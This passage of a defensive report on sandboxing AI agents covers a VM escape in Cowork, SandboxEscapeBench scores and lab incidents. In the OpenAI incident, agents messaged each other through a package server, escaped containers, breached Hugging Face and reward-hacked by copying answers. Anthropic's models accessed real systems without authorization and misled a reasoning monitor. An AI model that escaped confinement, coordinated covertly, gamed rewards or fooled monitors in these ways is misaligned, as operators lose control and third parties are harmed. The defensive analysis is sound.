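The researchers have the better case, though that classification has some merit because the kernel flaw was in Linux and not in Anthropic's code. Anthropic had said that it designed the virtual machine so that only the workspace would be at risk if Claude misbehaved, and an agent that reads the rest of the disk has crossed that limit.

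### The move to the cloud

According to The Next Web, Anthropic later released a version of Cowork that runs sessions in the cloud by default, which avoids the local escape. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* also counts the change as a partial mitigation. The change was probably not a response to the published research. MacRumors' *Claude Cowork Expands to iPhone and the Web* (2026) reports that the cloud version launched on July 7, more than two weeks before the disclosure, and TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported at the time that the cloud would be the default. Anthropic could, however, have learned of the flaw privately before the launch.

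Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. Its *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* presents the change as a way for work to continue after the user closes the laptop. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic added in an October post that people had disliked the local virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). Neither source mentions SharedRoot.

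Far fewer people should now be exposed, because on individual Pro and Max plans only tasks started on the device before October 6, 2026 still run locally. Other existing desktop deployments can continue to use local sessions through a setting described in Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, but the newer version that combines Cowork with ordinary chat lacks that setting. The Next Web advises people who stay with local sessions to restrict what the host shares and to turn off unprivileged user namespaces in the guest. Restricting what the host shares is the better protection, because it would still help after the next kernel flaw.

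In a cloud session, Claude gets local files by sending requests to the desktop application rather than by mounting the user's folder. The application opens files only in folders the user has connected and checks each request against the user's permissions. Code in the cloud therefore cannot replace a directory on the user's disk while the application is checking it, unless another local tool does so on its behalf. The application still has to handle symlinks that were already in the folder.

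Ana loses some privacy this way, since any local file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic also points out that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does with the access it has. If Ana has connected her email, Claude can read it whether the code runs in the cloud or on her computer.

### How much isolation to use

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorized actions. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, notes that formal guidance will eventually replace this advice. The NCSC wants organizations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to depend only on safeguards built into the model.

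The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC's scale of isolation ranges from an agent running alongside other work with no separation to an agent with dedicated hardware. A virtual machine falls between the two because it has its own kernel but shares the physical computer. For especially risky work, the NCSC considers the most robust choice to be a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance.

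The NCSC also warns that agents may find and exploit mistakes in a sandbox's configuration, and recommends using several layers of isolation and regularly checking that each is set up as intended. SharedRoot supports both recommendations, because a check from the guest administrator's position would have found the mount, and a second layer on the host could have limited what the file-sharing program could open.

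Anthropic calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation available for Claude Code, and suggests using one where a security policy requires a separate kernel. An agent can still escape through the shared resources that make a virtual machine useful. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an agent that quickly escaped from a virtual machine when told to try.

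### What stronger isolation costs

A native sandbox such as bubblewrap adds little delay to each command, while a virtual machine has to start an operating system before the agent can run anything. That startup delay matters less in a session that lasts for hours than in one that runs a single command.

A virtual machine also has more ways to fail. On Windows, local Cowork sessions can stop working because a background service isn't running or because the computer stores new applications on a different drive. These faults don't weaken security if the product refuses to run commands until someone fixes them, but they give developers a reason to move parts out of the virtual machine, which is how Cowork's agent loop came to run on the host.

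Companies also lose sight of what the agent is doing. Many run endpoint detection software, which checks the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. This software cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, because the isolation that contains Claude also keeps other programs out, and it cannot monitor cloud sessions at all. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs but acknowledges that retrieving records later is not the same as live monitoring. If an agent tests the limits of its virtual machine, the company's security team may not find out until the session has ended.

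## Does a capable agent defeat every filesystem boundary?

The record of escapes suggests a pessimistic argument about sandboxes, with four premises:

1. Every boundary has flaws.
2. A capable agent will find them.
3. Attempts are cheap, and the agent can repeat them.
4. One success is enough.

If all four hold for the same boundary, it will eventually fail. But the evidence for them tends to come from different systems. One experiment uses containers with known holes and another uses a simulated company network, and neither is good evidence about a patched file tool that opens everything through `openat2`.

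### Flawed products and sound mechanisms

The claim that every boundary has flaws is well supported if "boundary" means a whole product. Since 2025, researchers have reported escapes from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Docker, runc and Cowork's virtual machine. But the claim is too broad for some mechanisms inside such products. For example, an agent can't exploit a race condition in a lookup through `openat2` unless the kernel has a bug.

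When the kernel enforces the boundary, an agent has to find a kernel bug rather than a mistake in a product's own path checks. A product can have dozens of those checks, and only one company may have reviewed them. Kernels do have bugs, but many companies depend on the code behind `openat2`, and one fix there would repair every program that uses it.

### SandboxEscapeBench

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can escape vulnerable containers. The researchers, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, built SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. They put a known weakness in each task and checked that a reference solution worked. Four tasks involve Kubernetes, eight the container runtime or its configuration, and six the Linux kernel.

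The agent could run commands in a container, usually with administrator rights. The researchers told it to escape and read a file outside the container, but didn't tell it which weakness to look for. It had a network connection but no search tool, and nobody monitored it. The container ran inside a virtual machine, which also held the target file, so an agent that escaped the container was still confined to the virtual machine.

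One expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, based on how long a specialist would need, and two others rated the tasks independently with similar results. Specialists should solve tasks at levels 1 and 2 in under half an hour. Each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both scored 40% at level 3, and no model solved anything at levels 4 or 5. Smaller models did much worse overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. The easiest tasks used mistakes developers often make in hastily built tools, such as running a container with too many privileges or giving it write access to a host directory.

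By spring 2026 the results were out of date. The researchers tested newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens, and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five tries, including those at levels 4 and 5. Some of the improvement may come from the token limit, which was 40 times higher than before. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

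| Model | Failed attempts | Failures in which the sandbox crashed | Success rate, if the model made all 90 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 64% |

In the crashes, the agent broke its own environment while trying to escape and could not continue. Marchand and colleagues count these as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crash, so the benchmark contains no case in which that model failed to escape a sandbox that kept working until the end.

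In another experiment, the researchers told the agent what kind of weakness it faced. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on the hard tasks but helped GPT-5 little, except when its token budget was small. Much of Opus 4.5's difficulty was therefore in knowing where to look, and published security advisories provide the same kind of help.

SandboxEscapeBench tests whether an agent can use each of 18 known holes that an operator has left open. None of the tasks includes a patched, correctly configured container, so even a perfect score would not show that an agent can escape from one. A score of zero is also weak evidence of safety. Marchand and colleagues warn that an agent that fails within one token budget may succeed with a larger one, and within months, models had solved every task that none could solve in the first round.

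The models also found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended, some of which relied on default login credentials in the virtual machine. The researchers had left these routes open by mistake, even though they were specialists building a containment test, and they closed them after the models found them.

### Flaws that nobody planted

An agent has to find a flaw that the defenders don't know about to defeat a patched boundary. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) is strong evidence that current models can find such flaws on a company network. Zero Energy is a simulated network with no deliberately planted way in and stronger defences than the Institute's earlier simulated networks. Both GPT-6 models broke into it in every completed run without human help, and did original security research to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol,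 an earlier model, never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which would have less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below about 78%. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The Institute had also turned off the model's cyber safeguards. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

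The test concerned networks rather than file confinement. A company network has many machines, accounts and services, and a mistake in any of them may let an intruder go further. An agent in a container with one shared folder has much less to attack, mainly the kernel and the programs that handle the folder. Given the result, it is unsafe to assume that an agent can use only published flaws, but the test doesn't show how often an agent would find a new flaw in a small, well-made boundary.

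Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Virtual machines are not necessarily fully hardened. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), Schneier quotes a tester who concluded from trials of GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain such an agent.

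### What happened in the laboratories

The pessimistic argument also assumes that the agent will try to escape. In benchmarks, researchers tell it to. Outside benchmarks, Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. Anthropic gives no count and doesn't describe the sandboxes, so its account doesn't show how common or how difficult such escapes are. It does confirm that an agent can cross a boundary simply because it is in the way of a task.

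The largest known case happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in May and June, agents in training runs discovered they could leave messages for each other on the server that supplied their software packages. They also exploited that server to get online. OpenAI had meant to isolate many of these agents from one another and from the internet. In July, agents stuck on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers.

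The test gave the agents a reason to persist. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

OpenAI's technical report describes several failures of isolation that bear on files:

- On July 9, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machines that held their containers.
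- On July 19, agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to get out of a container and take over the machine underneath.
- At Hugging Face, a server processed a dataset that an agent had uploaded and returned the server's own local files, including credentials. The server was a confused deputy.
- In training, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited the test interface to reach the directory that held the original, copied the answer and received a reward for it.

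The rewards matter because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed their environment beyond the permitted limits more and more often during one of the training runs for the main model in the incident. An operator who lets escapes earn rewards in training may therefore face a more persistent agent later.

Misconfiguration explains only part of this. The package server's shared credential was a poor choice, and *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) criticizes OpenAI for rebuilding the server in July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in the package software. Correct settings would not have revealed them, although OpenAI could have made them unreachable by giving the agents a read-only copy of the packages they needed.

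Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's because Claude did not need to break out. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The test environments, which Irregular had built, were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left one open.

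In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four cases can't be used to calculate a rate of misbehaviour, because the model had no opening of this kind in most of those runs.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because Claude had said it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew much of that defence, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had risked harm to finish their tasks. In reruns with clearer evidence that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 continued to take offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

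When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems. Even at 30%, an operator could not rely on the model's behavior as a safeguard.

| Incident | How the model reached outside systems | Does misconfiguration explain it? |
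|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July | Unknown flaws in the package server; also stolen credentials and an unpatched kernel | Partly |
| Anthropic, four cases found in July and August | An internet connection left open by mistake | It explains the access, but not what the models did with it |
| UK AI Security Institute, reported August 4 | The Institute had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access | No, because the access was deliberate |

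Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the last case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet but did not have to cross a technical boundary to reach it. Of the three rows, only OpenAI's includes agents defeating isolation that was in place. Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented its four incidents.

### What an attempt costs

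Many of the early SandboxEscapeBench runs cost about one dollar. Longer attempts cost more, but Thesis9 puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against Zero Energy at only $50. These costs will not deter anyone who wants a valuable credential, and an attack with a small chance of success becomes likely to succeed if it is repeated enough times.

Unlike an outside attacker, though, an agent that tries to escape from its own operator spends the operator's money and runs on the operator's computers. Ana can limit how many tokens her agent uses, end the session, and delete everything it leaves behind. The agents most active in OpenAI's incident had unusually large reasoning budgets, which OpenAI had provided.

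Models also differ in how long they keep trying. In SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, while Opus 4.5 never did.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less when they fail for the same reason. Anthropic reports that hidden malicious instructions got past Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5% to 6% of cases when the attacker could try 100 times and adapt. If the 100 attempts had been independent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in about 9.5% of cases. The actual rate was lower even though the attacker could adapt, presumably because some cases resisted everything the attacker tried. Still, the rise from 0.1% to over 5% shows that a single-attempt score can greatly understate the risk from repeated attempts.

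Detection can limit how many attempts an agent gets, and a crashed sandbox is easy to detect. But stopping an agent after its first failure protects a boundary only if the first attempt usually fails. If an operator permanently stopped every agent after its first crash, Mythos Preview would get only one attempt at each SandboxEscapeBench task, and by the estimate above it would still succeed 84% of the time.

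Operators also have to act on alerts. OpenAI's monitoring raised one on June 27, and staff traced the activity to the test but decided not to stop it. Eight days later they found that agents had taken over the package server. Staff repaired the server and let testing resume. OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on July 19. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August.

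OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But one of Anthropic's new monitors of this kind would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A separate monitor that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests. For filesystem confinement, a record of which files the kernel opened is useful because the agent's explanations cannot change it.

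### When one success is enough

An agent needs to escape only once to leak a credential. Once it has sent Ana's key to someone else, closing the hole does not make the key secret again, although she can replace it. She may be able to undo an unwanted change to a file if she has a backup that the agent could not reach.

However, an agent that breaks through one layer may still be unable to reach the key. Every agent that escaped from its container in SandboxEscapeBench was still inside a virtual machine. Running Ana's container in a virtual machine would likewise protect her key from an agent that escaped the container, provided the virtual machine did not give the agent access to her home directory.

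How much protection several layers provide depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose an agent breaks each of two layers in 5% of sessions. If the failures are independent, it breaks both in 0.25% of sessions. If the layers also share a weakness that defeats both in 1% of sessions, it breaks both in about 1.2%, roughly five times as often. At OpenAI, network controls at first stopped an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, but the agent got around them through the package server, which had permission to use the network. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls.

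Layers also help less if the agent can keep its progress between attempts. Suppose it has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking each of two layers per attempt. If every attempt starts from a clean system, the agent must break both layers in the same attempt, which takes 10,000 attempts on average. If it can stay past the first layer while working on the second, it needs about 200.

OpenAI's agents had this advantage. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache and used them to regain administrator access. Rebuilding a sandbox after each task prevents this only if agents can't leave anything useful in a shared cache, volume or workspace.

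### Green's argument

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, sees a further problem in how OpenAI's agents influenced each other. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he observes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared package cache, and that those instructions changed what other agents did. He then imagines people's personal agents influencing each other the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. That would provide what a computer worm needs: a message that takes control of an agent and an agent that will pass the message on.

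OpenAI has published evidence that models will spread self-replicating instructions of this kind, though Green notes that nobody has yet seen this outside a laboratory. His argument doesn't depend on any sandbox failing technically, because each agent can stay within its own limits while the messages move between them.

A message cannot give an agent access to more files. If Ana's key is not in the agent's file tree, a worm that takes control of the agent can't use the agent to read the key. Someone who worries that an agent will obey the wrong person therefore has more reason to use filesystem confinement.

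That reply covers only files that none of the connected agents can reach. Suppose one of Ana's agents can read a customer database but has no internet access, and another has internet access but can't read the database. If both can write to and read from the same folder, the first can pass records to the second, which can send them out. Each sandbox was meant to prevent this leak, but it can happen without either one failing.

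Green is therefore right that sandboxing agents one at a time isn't enough. To judge what a compromised group could do, an operator has to add up the access of every agent that shares a channel. Removing unnecessary channels helps, and OpenAI removed its package server from the research sandboxes after the incident. People are less likely to give up email or shared documents, since those are often why they want an agent.

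### Whether AI helps the defenders more

The skills that let an agent escape also let it find flaws for someone to fix. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. Researchers using AI have found flaws in the container software runc and containerd, which gives this claim some support.

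However, AI can speed up finding flaws more than fixing them. The average number of known but unfixed flaws equals the rate of discovery times the average time to fix one. If researchers find ten flaws a month in the software Ana uses, and each fix takes three months to reach her, her software has about 30 known, unfixed flaws at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery and the delay stays the same, it has about 90. Ana is better off only if AI also shortens the delay, or once researchers begin to run out of flaws to find.

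Attackers can also learn what to look for from a published fix. Opus 4.5 did much better on hard tasks when given a hint, and the agents that escaped a container at OpenAI on July 19 started from a published attack. Ana therefore gains little from the discovery of a flaw until she installs the update.

Defenders have two advantages that don't depend on fixing flaws quickly. They can choose a design such as capability-relative resolution, which removes a whole class of flaws. They can also use their sandbox's source code and settings to attack it before trusting it, and change it if it fails.

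OpenAI now does the latter on a large scale. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes moving training and testing of its most advanced models to offline environments and using its strongest models to attack those environments. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These results show that the testing was worthwhile and that a hardened virtual machine can fail against an agent that looks for escapes.

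OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes testing that is now continual. Repeated tests are more useful than a single approval because a sandbox that passes today may fail after a software update or a changed mount. However, the models doing the testing may miss flaws that a later, more capable model would find.

OpenAI has also prepared for containment to fail. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and it can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. That is fast enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes days, but an agent can read a credential in less time, so credentials still have to be kept out of its reach.

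### Which premises hold, and where

The four premises fare differently against each design:

| Premise | Check-then-use, in a workspace the agent can change | Capability-relative resolution | Container that shares the host's kernel | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary has flaws | Yes, because the race is part of the design | Not for symlinks and races, unless the kernel has a bug; hard links and unprotected calls remain | Yes if it is unpatched or misconfigured; otherwise likely | Likely, especially in the programs that share files and emulate hardware |
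| A capable agent will find them | Yes | It may find a call that the developers forgot to protect | Yes if they are public; sometimes if they are not | Sometimes, as OpenAI's own tests found |
| Attempts are cheap and repeatable | Yes, and each try may work | Yes, but repetition does not help against the protected lookup | Yes, until a crash or an alarm stops the agent | Yes, until a crash or an alarm stops the agent |
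| One success is enough | Yes, if the program can open the secret | Yes, if an unprotected call can open the secret | Yes, unless another layer separates the container from the secret | Yes, if the secret is on the host and nothing else protects it |

A capable agent can defeat check-then-use whenever it can change the workspace during the check. SandboxEscapeBench provides strong evidence that it can also escape containers with known flaws. Capability-relative resolution, however, blocks the attacks its design covers no matter how capable the agent is.

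It is plausible but unproven that a capable agent can defeat every container and virtual machine, even those that are patched and carefully configured. OpenAI's agents escaped from some hardened virtual machines, but GPT-6 Astra did not defeat the fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. An operator can still keep a secret off the host entirely, so that an agent that takes over the host can't read it there.
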